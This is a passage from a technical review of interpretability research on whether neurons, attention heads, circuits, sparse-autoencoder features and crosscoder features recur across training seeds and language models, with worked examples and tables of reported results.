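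In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons. Size can't fully explain the difference, though, because Pythia-160M is about as large as GPT-2 small.

In GPT-2 medium, the highest and lowest of a neuron's best correlations with the four other models differed by only 0.05 on average, so a neuron without a close match in one model rarely had one in another. A single badly matched model therefore doesn't explain the low counts either. Most neurons' best matches were at a similar depth.

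The rule allows several neurons in model a to match the same neuron in model b. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among the universal neurons, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. The number of universal neurons is therefore not a count of distinct shared features.

### Shared features without shared neurons

Two networks can share features but not neurons, as networks A and B do. Linear CKA between them is 1, but A's first unit, x₁, has a correlation of only 0.71 with each of B's units.

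The correlation falls further in wider layers. Suppose one model represents a feature on a single neuron and another spreads it evenly over n uncorrelated neurons. The single neuron's correlation with each of the others is 1/√n, which is 0.1 if n is 100. If n is four or more, the correlation is at most 0.5, so the neuron fails the test even if the baseline is zero.

Neurons that respond to several features cause a similar problem. If a neuron in one model responds equally to features f and g, and a neuron in another responds equally to f and h, the correlation between the two neurons is 0.5 when the features are independent. Neither neuron counts as universal, even though both models represent f.

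We'd therefore expect few neurons to match if models share features but distribute them differently over their neurons, though a low count doesn't prove that they do. Other evidence also suggests it. When Nelson and colleagues fitted maps between two copies of Pythia-160M, a rotation worked better than a reordering of the units. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, which look for features in combinations of neurons, are one alternative.

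### What the universal neurons do

Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally respond very strongly, as a neuron devoted to a single feature would. The other neurons' inputs typically follow something close to a normal distribution. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of the universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contains a digit. They scored each test by how much of a neuron's variance it explained. The main families were:

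- Unigram neurons respond to one word or part of a word, and are most common in the first two layers. Some respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters.
- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma.
- Position neurons respond to how far into the text a token is.
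- Syntax neurons respond to properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms.
- Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, such as medical text or places in Canada.

Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by the model's output weights also gives an estimate of how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score. Nearly all the universal neurons in later layers had a clear effect of this kind. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set. Partition neurons raise the scores of one part of the vocabulary, such as tokens that begin with a space, and lower the scores of the rest.

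These roles recur more widely than the correlation count suggests. In all five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle layer onwards, until suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end of the network. The pattern is largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models have similar numbers of neurons in each role, whether or not individual neurons in different models respond to the same text.

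A few neurons affect the model's predictions less directly. One in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has large outgoing weights but little direct effect on any token's score. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at higher values, the final normalization step divided the residual stream by a larger number. This moved all the scores closer together and made the model less certain of its prediction. In some cases, a higher activation made the model more certain, so they don't claim to have the full mechanism.

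Other neurons can switch an attention head off by making it attend to the beginning of the text. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, attending to that position produces an output 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this by deleting one neuron's contribution to a head, after which the head attended less to the beginning and its output grew.

### When universal neurons emerge, and what happens without them

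Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the count for the five GPT-2 small models at three points in training. They used 5 million tokens and scored each pair of models separately instead of averaging a neuron's score over four pairs.

| Excess correlation required | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
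| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

At the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, the share of universal neurons was already more than four-fifths of its value at 300,000 steps. Most universal neurons therefore emerge before that checkpoint, so this experiment can't show when. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the last figure in the table from 11.3% to 2.4%.

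More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the later checkpoint. This share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5.

Nandan and colleagues tested whether these neurons matter by setting their outputs to zero. This raised the model's loss and changed its predictions much more than doing the same to non-universal neurons. The effect was greatest in the first layer, where Gurnee and colleagues had found many neurons that respond to particular words.

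Universal neurons plausibly matter, since they also have unusually large weights. The paper's report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons, about 94% of the total, had a minimal effect is harder to accept. It would mean that GPT-2 small barely needs most of its feed-forward neurons, so the result needs independent confirmation.

### Attention heads

Heads are easier to compare than neurons because their attention patterns have the same meaning in every model. For each token in a prompt, the pattern records how much the head attends to that token and each earlier one. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used these patterns in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* to compare models with 26 designs. They trained 50 copies of each design with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each version of GPT-2 small.

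To score a head, they computed the cosine similarity between its attention patterns and those of every head in the same layer of another copy. They averaged each similarity over 100 prompts, kept the best match, and averaged the result over all the other copies:

stability of head i = meanₙ maxⱼ meanₚ cos(Aᵢ(p), Aⱼ(p)),

where n runs over the copies, j over the heads in the same layer of copy n, and p over the prompts. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5. The dip in the middle was deeper in models with more layers. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched best at the same depth, though the middle heads often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

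Unlike the neuron count, this score has no baseline. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble others in their own layer more than heads in middle layers do. An early head may therefore have a good match because many heads in its layer behave alike.

The prompt's length also affects the score, because the first token can attend only to itself. If one head always attends to the previous token and another to the current one, their attention patterns still match at the first token. Their cosine similarity is therefore 1/n for a prompt of n tokens, which is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer, and this effect could account for some of the fall.

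The amount of recurrence also depends on the optimizer, so the architecture and data alone don't determine it. Replacing Adam with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step independently of the gradient, made heads more stable in the eight- and twelve-layer models and hardly affected how well the models predicted text.

Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. But they measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads by the cosine similarity of their attention patterns, and these scores can't be compared directly. When they removed heads one at a time, the less stable heads tended to matter more in deeper layers, but the correlations were small and noisy.

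### Heads with a known job

Another approach is to define a function and check whether every model has an attention head that performs it. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine seeds of each size. He scored every head by the average share of attention from each token to the one immediately before it, then tracked each model's highest score during training.

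The scores rose at almost the same time in every model, around step 1,000 (roughly 2 billion tokens). A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance. The correlation between two models' curves averaged 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. The layer in which the heads formed was less predictable. In the smallest model, for example, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the heads may still differ in their effect on the output.

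Induction heads are the best-known case of a recurring head. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, trained four copies of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and eight heads per layer. Every copy had at least one induction head in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first, which induction heads rely on. Two copies had two of each, and the other two had one of each. Every copy also had a single head that attends to the current token.

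So 16 of the 64 heads have a specific function. The other 48 seem to help predict common sequences of tokens. We can call these a recurring type too, but the label is so broad that two heads could share it and have learned entirely different sequences.

Induction heads also vary in strength. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) compares the eight second-layer heads in each of five copies of a small model, trained from different random seeds to learn from examples in the prompt. The stronger a head's induction behaviour, the better the model did when that head was the only one left in its layer. The main results about the circuit's parts held across the seeds.

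*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that induction heads emerge at consistent times across seeds, with tight confidence intervals based on three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and context length.

### Circuits

There is less evidence about whole circuits. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya (2026) studied how models learn indirect-object identification, the task with John and Mary. Early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name, and their accuracy falls below one half before they learn the task. Dahiya found similar reversals in a separately trained 160-million-parameter model, two independently trained GPT-2 models and OLMo, another family of language models.

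At three Pythia sizes, Dahiya copied one head's final weights into the early checkpoint. This recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement in the score difference between the two names from that checkpoint to the end of training. The early mistake and a large part of its correction therefore recur across models, but this does not show that every part of the finished circuit recurs.

Méloux and colleagues found that even searches on one model can give different circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes repeated searches for a circuit in a single trained model, in which only the search's random seed changed. Two runs typically shared about 20% of the connections found by either. Across 20 runs on Pythia-160M for the task with names, only 50 of 11,112 connections were in every circuit.

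A model can use one mechanism even when the circuits extracted from it differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examined 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens, extracted from five Pythia models using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits contained different connections, but in the models with more than 70 million parameters, a core shared by most frequency groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

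*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) avoids the randomness of a search by testing all 144 heads and all 10,296 pairs of heads in each of the five GPT-2 small models from the Mistral set and in OpenAI's original. Each interchange intervention swaps the outputs of a set of heads at the last token between prompts that repeat different names, and succeeds if the model's preferred answer switches too. The size of the smallest successful set can be compared across seeds without matching heads between models, but two circuits of equal size may still work differently.

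### The counts side by side

| What was counted | Models | Matching rule | What recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons (Gurnee and colleagues) | GPT-2 medium, 5 seeds | Mean excess correlation above 0.5 | 1.3% |
| Neurons (Gurnee and colleagues) | GPT-2 small, 5 seeds | Same | 4.2% |
| Neurons (Nandan and colleagues) | GPT-2 small, 5 seeds, 300,000 steps | Excess correlation above 0.5 in each pair | 5.7% |
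| Attention heads (Bali and colleagues) | 8 layers, 50 seeds | Most similar attention pattern in the same layer | No share; similarity of 0.70 in layer 5 and about 1.0 in layer 1 |
| Previous-token heads (Trott) | Pythia, 4 sizes, 9 seeds each | Attention to the previous token | No share; similar timing, less consistent position |
| Induction heads (Wang and colleagues) | 3 million parameters, 4 seeds | Induction behaviour | At least one in all 4 runs |
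| Circuit connections (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*) | One trained Pythia-160M, 20 searches | Same connection | 0.45% in all 20 circuits |

The first two rows are comparable because they use the same rule. The 4.2% and 5.7% figures for GPT-2 small come from the same set of models, but they can't be compared because the studies used different amounts of text, different checkpoints and different ways of combining the pairs.

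A similarity of 0.70 between attention patterns doesn't mean that 70% of heads recur. Every run had an induction head, but only six of the 64 heads in those four models were induction heads, so this result doesn't show that all heads recur. The neuron studies measured how many of a model's neurons have a counterpart, whereas the induction study tested whether a model has at least one head of a given type, which is a much easier criterion to meet.

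The 0.45% for circuit connections does not measure how many recur after retraining, because all 20 searches used the same model. It also depends on the number of searches, since each additional circuit can shrink the set of connections common to them all but never enlarge it.

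## How many sparse-autoencoder features recur across seeds and models

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features that are spread over several neurons. They represent a layer's activations using many directions, only a few of which are active at once. A researcher can train one autoencoder on each model and count how many directions in one have a counterpart in the other. But autoencoders are also trained from a random seed, so we first need to know how well two autoencoders trained on the same model agree.

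### The autoencoder and its dictionary

For a layer's activation vector h, a standard sparse autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder turns h into a longer list f, often with 16 to 64 times as many values as the layer has units, and the decoder uses f to reconstruct h. Training minimizes the average over tokens of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

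Column i of W_dec is a direction dᵢ in the layer's activation space, so ĥ = b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ. These columns are the entries of the dictionary, and fᵢ is how strongly entry i is active. Researchers usually fix the length of every column at 1, because shrinking fᵢ and lengthening dᵢ could otherwise lower the penalty without making f sparser. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest values in f and sets the rest to zero.

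Networks A and B show why this could help. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are never negative and rarely nonzero at the same time. A good dictionary for A then has the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a good dictionary for B has (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Each dictionary has one entry that is active when x₁ is nonzero and one that is active when x₂ is nonzero, although both of B's units respond to both inputs.

Researchers often call a sparse autoencoder's dictionary entries "features", which makes it easy to confuse two questions: whether two autoencoders trained on the same model learn the same entries, and whether two models represent the same features.

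### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared dictionaries as follows:

1. Train two TopK autoencoders on the same layer, with the same data in the same order but different seeds.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every decoder column in one and every decoder column in the other.
3. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity.
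4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the encoder's weights.
5. Count an entry as shared if both matchings give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

With dictionaries of 32,768 entries trained on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared. With about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Both the model and the dictionary were larger for Llama, so we can't separate their effects from this comparison. When Paulo and Belrose varied only the dictionary size on Pythia-160M, larger dictionaries overlapped less. A higher k also reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

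They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often each dictionary entry reappears across runs. They counted an entry as present in another run if any of that run's decoder columns had a similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, entries reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

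Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested on Pythia-70M whether a similarity threshold of 0.7 is too lenient, since it allows matched directions to be up to 46° apart. When they randomly rotated one of the dictionaries, no pair reached 0.7, so chance matches are not a problem. Matched entries were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had a median correlation of at most 0.03.

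| Study | Model | Entries | An entry counts if it reappears | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | in one other run, by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | in one other run, by encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | in one other run, by decoder (average) | about 75% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | in at least 95% of 95 other runs, by decoder | 52% |
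| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | in both of two other runs, by decoder | 64% |

The two GPT-2 rows describe the same dictionaries, so the counting rule alone can change the share of recurring features from 75% to 52%. Requiring one-to-one matches matters much less, since Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same set of matched entries with the Hungarian algorithm. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the average best similarity, the share of entries above 0.7, and a stricter share that also requires the encoders to agree.

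All three studies in the table gave every run the same data in the same order, so they measure only the effect of the autoencoder's starting weights. Lim and colleagues note that a shared order probably makes entries easier to match.

### Can training make dictionaries more consistent?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report consistency routinely and can raise it by choosing the right autoencoder. If entries change from run to run, the work of labelling them has to start again after every run. Their score is the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching M of n entries,

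PW-MCC = (1/n) max_M Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)|,

where the sum runs over the matched pairs. TopK autoencoders with 16,384 entries reached about 0.80 on layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

An average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the entries were shared. For example, three quarters of the entries could match at 0.95 and the rest at 0.35. Song and colleagues' dictionaries still seem more consistent than Paulo and Belrose's. About 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, though this threshold is lower than Paulo and Belrose's and the comparison ignores the encoder. Song and colleagues also used half as many entries, a different part of the layer, and the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

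The most frequently active entries were the most consistent. Entries active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those active on more than 26,700 per million. Song and colleagues therefore recommend reporting consistency by frequency.

They also tested autoencoders on synthetic data with known features. With 16 features and 16 dictionary entries, the entries TopK learned had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features, compared with 0.63 for the standard autoencoder. With 80 features and 160 entries, the best-matching entries had a similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but two dictionaries had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other. Several entries can match the same feature well, and different runs learn different ones. The comparison between dictionaries also includes all 160 entries, while the comparison with the true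 features includes only the best 80. Two dictionaries can therefore differ even if each contains every feature. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so this explanation is hard to test on real dictionaries.

The studies differ on which type of autoencoder is most consistent. Song and colleagues ranked TopK above the standard ReLU version on Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse on GPT-2, even at the same level of sparsity, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. In their results below, explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoder reproduces. JumpReLU is a variant that learns a separate activation threshold for each entry.

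| Autoencoder on GPT-2 | Active entries per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The ReLU dictionaries were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the ReLU dictionaries had many rarely active entries that matched poorly and lowered the average. The ranking may therefore depend on the training recipe as much as on the activation function.

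The share of stable features can depend heavily on k, the number of active entries. In Lim and colleagues' dictionaries, it fell from 64% at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. The layer has only 512 units, so a description with 256 active entries is hardly sparse. Most entries at k = 256 were rarely or never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

Longer training reduces the share of unstable entries only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens, the share levelled off at about 8%. They had more success by pooling entries from several runs, keeping the ones that reappeared most often and briefly training a new autoencoder that started from them. The new autoencoder had far fewer unstable entries and reconstructed the activations almost as well as the original, but the method requires training several dictionaries first.

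### Are the unmatched entries noise?

Some unmatched entries have clear meanings. In one of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries, an entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and their similarity was only 0.10. A single dictionary can therefore lack an interpretable entry that appears in a dictionary from another run.

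But a plausible explanation of an entry doesn't show that the entry will recur. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic explanations could still score well, but few entries were stable.

For the trained GPT-2, the unstable entries mattered less than the stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable entries, and more often responded to fragments of words. To compensate for this difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones. Removing the stable entries still worsened the reconstruction and the model's predictions more.

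Taken together, the unstable entries from one run occupied much the same subspace as those from another, so different runs may describe the same part of the activation space with different directions. Suppose one dictionary covers a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both cover the same space, but no direction in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none of them match under the 0.7 rule.

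Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with synthetic data by placing 20 of 100 features in a shared plane within a 32-dimensional space. Entries for those 20 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while entries for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. The mechanism can therefore produce instability, but it may not explain every unstable entry in GPT-2.

### Dictionaries for two models

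Matching directions by cosine similarity works only if both dictionaries describe the same activation space. A's entry for x₁, (1, 0), has a similarity of 0.71 with both of B's entries, so this measure can't identify which one represents x₁. Studies of two models therefore match entries by which inputs activate them.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (*Towards Universality*, 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads and carries information forward in a running state. They trained a ReLU autoencoder with 24,576 features on the output of every block in both models, then ran the models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they recorded the highest Pearson correlation with any Mamba feature, in any layer. These correlations averaged 0.74, and more than 30% of the Pythia features had a match above 0.95. They found almost no similarity when they compared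 individual neurons in the same way.

Matches usually occurred at similar relative depths. A feature from one of Pythia's 12 layers tended to match a feature at about twice that layer number in Mamba, which has 24 layers.

Models with similar features can still have different circuits. Both the transformer and Mamba can continue a repeated sequence, which transformers do using induction heads. If B followed A earlier in the text, the transformer stores the link between them at B's position, but Mamba stores it one position later. Wang and colleagues regard these as slightly different implementations of the same algorithm.

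Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether matched entries are also arranged similarly in the two models. They paired each entry with the most correlated entry in the other model. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs whose most activating tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several entries had the same partner. This usually left 10% to 30% of the pairs. They used SVCCA and RSA to compare the decoder columns of the remaining pairs, treating each model's columns as a representation with one row per entry instead of one per input.

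For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 when the same entries were paired at random. The entries that remained after filtering were therefore arranged in related ways, though the distances between them agreed much less, as measured by RSA. Both scores exclude the 70% to 90% of pairs that the filters usually removed, and the comparison with random pairing doesn't correct for that selection.

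### How much of the difference comes from the autoencoders?

Wang and colleagues measured the noise from the autoencoders by repeating their comparison with fewer differences between the two sides:

| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Autoencoders only | 0.81 |
| Autoencoders and the model's training seed | 0.76 |
| Autoencoders and the model's architecture | 0.74 |

A perfect match would score 1. Two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model score 0.19 below that, which is nearly three quarters of the shortfall between Pythia and Mamba. Compared with this same-model score, the score is 0.05 lower when Pythia is retrained and 0.07 lower when the second model is Mamba. Without the same-model comparison in the first row, a reader could easily mistake most of the autoencoders' disagreement for a difference between the models.

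The gap of 0.02 between the last two rows is less certain. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia entry has twice as many candidates to match, which could raise its best correlation. Many of the closest matches were entries that respond to a single token, which autoencoders trained on random transformers can also learn. Some of the similarity may therefore come from the text rather than from what the models learned. Lan and colleagues found very little similarity between dictionaries from a trained and a randomized Pythia-70M, but those autoencoders were trained on only 100 million tokens.

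In Lan and colleagues' study, the similarity between autoencoders trained on the same model from different seeds varied widely by model. Two sets trained on Pythia-70M had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 at corresponding layers, while the score for a one-layer model trained on simple stories was 0.94. The score of 0.70 for the two Gemma models lies between these values, but without a comparison of two seeds on either Gemma model, we can't tell how close it is to the highest score the method could give.

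Shared seeds can also make dictionaries look too similar. According to Paulo and Belrose, every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Comparisons between its autoencoders of the same dimensions are therefore not independent.

The share of features that recur between two models should be compared with the share that recur between two autoencoders trained on the same model, using the same kind of autoencoder, dictionary size, amount of training and matching rule. If two dictionaries for one model share 75% of their entries and dictionaries for two different models share 60%, only the 15-point difference is evidence that the models differ.

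A single missing entry is even weaker evidence of a difference between the models. At the rate Paulo and Belrose measured for Llama 3 8B, 70% of entries would have no counterpart even if the two models were identical. An entry that appears in nearly every dictionary for one model and in none of several for the other would be stronger evidence, though a combination of entries might still represent the feature in the second model. Crosscoders avoid the matching step by learning one dictionary for both models.

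## Crosscoders: one dictionary of features for two models

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed training a single dictionary on both models at once, which avoids matching the entries of two dictionaries. Each entry has one activation per token, shared by both models, and a separate direction in each model. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and describe their results as preliminary.

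### Two sets of activations, one code

To train a crosscoder on two models, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and record the activations of one layer in each, h₁ and h₂, at every token.
2. Combine them into a single code, f = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + b), where E₁ and E₂ are the encoder's weights for the two models. The number fⱼ is the activation of entry j.
3. Reconstruct each model's activations from this code with that model's own decoder: ĥ₁ = Σⱼ fⱼuⱼ + c₁ and ĥ₂ = Σⱼ fⱼvⱼ + c₂. Entry j has the direction uⱼ in the first model and vⱼ in the second.
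4. Adjust all the weights to reduce the average over tokens of

‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h₂ − ĥ₂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖).

The last term keeps the code sparse, as in a sparse autoencoder. A crosscoder includes the lengths of the directions in this penalty instead of fixing them, so the lengths show how much each model's reconstruction depends on an entry.

In the example of networks A and B, suppose again that x₁ and x₂ are never negative and rarely nonzero together. A good crosscoder has one entry for x₁, with the direction (1, 0) in A and (1, 1) in B, and one for x₂, with the direction (0, 1) in A and (1, −1) in B. On the input (3, 0), A's activations are (3, 0) and B's are (3, 3), and the entry for x₁ reconstructs both with an activation of 3. A feature's directions in the two models can differ, as they do for x₁, because a crosscoder matches features by whether they are active on the same inputs.

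### Sorting entries by decoder norm

If an entry helps to reconstruct only one model, its direction in the other model should shrink to nothing. The usual test compares the two lengths:

Δⱼ = ½ (1 + (‖vⱼ‖ − ‖uⱼ‖) / max(‖uⱼ‖, ‖vⱼ‖)).

This is 0 if only the first model uses the entry in its reconstruction, 1 if only the second does, and 0.5 if the lengths are equal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied it to a base model and a version fine-tuned for conversation (the chat model). Their thresholds give these labels:

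| Length in base model | Length in chat model | Δ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | base-only (0 to 0.1) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | shared (0.4 to 0.6) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | none |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.975 | chat-only (0.9 to 1) |

The overall scale of each network's activations affects Δ. The entries for A and B have lengths 1 and √2, so Δ is about 0.65, just outside the shared range, only because B's activations are larger. Rescaling both networks' activations to the same typical size before training brings Δ back to 0.5.

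Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million entries on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic fine-tuned it. Nearly all the entries fell into three clear groups: those specific to Sonnet, those specific to the base model, and those shared by both. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 specific entries, together about 1% of the dictionary, and nearly all the rest were shared. Most shared entries had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had directions that were almost uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning changed how the model uses these concepts, but they did not test this.

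Some of the model-specific features had clear meanings, but most did not. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, also report that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on many inputs and to respond to several unrelated things. If fine-tuning had simply added new concepts, we would expect these features to be easier to interpret.

### Differences that the penalty creates

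Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to the chat model.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a component of length 1 to the chat model's activations and a component of length 0.3 to the base model's, and set fⱼ to 1 whenever the concept is present. If s is the length of the entry's direction in the base model, training minimizes

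(0.3 − s)² + λs.

The best length is 0.3 − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the base direction disappears and the chat direction shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Δ is therefore 1, so the entry counts as chat-only. The true lengths would give Δ = 0.85, which is outside the chat-only range.

The other problem, latent decoupling, can arise even if both models represent a concept equally strongly. A shared entry with length 1 in each model adds 2λ to the loss when its activation is 1. A chat-only entry and a base-only entry that are always active together add λ each and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is therefore the same, and training does not favor the shared entry. Penalizing √(‖uⱼ‖² + ‖vⱼ‖²) instead would reduce the shared entry's penalty to 1.41λ. But this rewards sharing, so Lindsey and colleagues suggest it for work in which finding model-specific features is not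 important.

### Latent scaling

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues check whether an apparently chat-only entry can help to explain the base model's activations. They find the number β that minimizes

Σ ‖βfⱼvⱼ − h_base‖²

over many tokens, where vⱼ is the entry's direction in the chat model. They fit a second β to the chat model's activations and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means that the entry is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, if the concept has the same direction in both models, the two values are 0.3/0.7 and 1/0.7. The ratio is 0.3, which recovers the base model's true share.

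The cause can be found from two more ratios. The error ratio uses the base model's reconstruction error in place of its activations, and a high value means that the crosscoder has left the concept out of the base reconstruction, as in complete shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses the reconstruction itself, and a high value means that other entries already represent the concept there, as in latent decoupling. Minder and colleagues accept an entry as chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

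Minder and colleagues tested crosscoders on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder with the standard penalty had 3,176 chat-only entries, but most failed the test. Error ratios reached about 0.5, and many reconstruction ratios were as high as those of shared entries. They also found pairs of chat-only and base-only entries with a cosine similarity of 1, which is what decoupling would produce. Similar errors occurred in crosscoders from an independent project, *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper*.

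To fix this, they replace the penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, it ranks all the values of fⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖), keeps the nk largest and sets the rest to zero. Nothing now pushes the base direction towards zero, so in the shrinkage example it keeps its length of 0.3. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a shared concept, because the split concept takes up two of the nk places instead of one.

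With about 100 active entries per token in each crosscoder, BatchTopK produced fewer chat-only entries than the standard penalty, but most of those it did produce passed. Minder and colleagues also compared the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only entries with the 3,176 BatchTopK entries that had the highest Δ. More of the BatchTopK entries passed, however strict the test was. With BatchTopK, Δ also became informative, with correlations of 0.87 with the error ratio and 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio. A higher Δ should go with lower ratios, so these positive values presumably describe the strength of the relationship. The results were similar for Llama 3 chat models and for models fine-tuned for reasoning and medicine.

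Latent scaling assumes that the chat model's direction is also meaningful in the base model. This assumption is reasonable after fine-tuning, which usually leaves the directions of most features in place. It doesn't hold for models trained separately, whose activation spaces have unrelated axes and may differ in width.

### Do the chat-specific entries affect behaviour?

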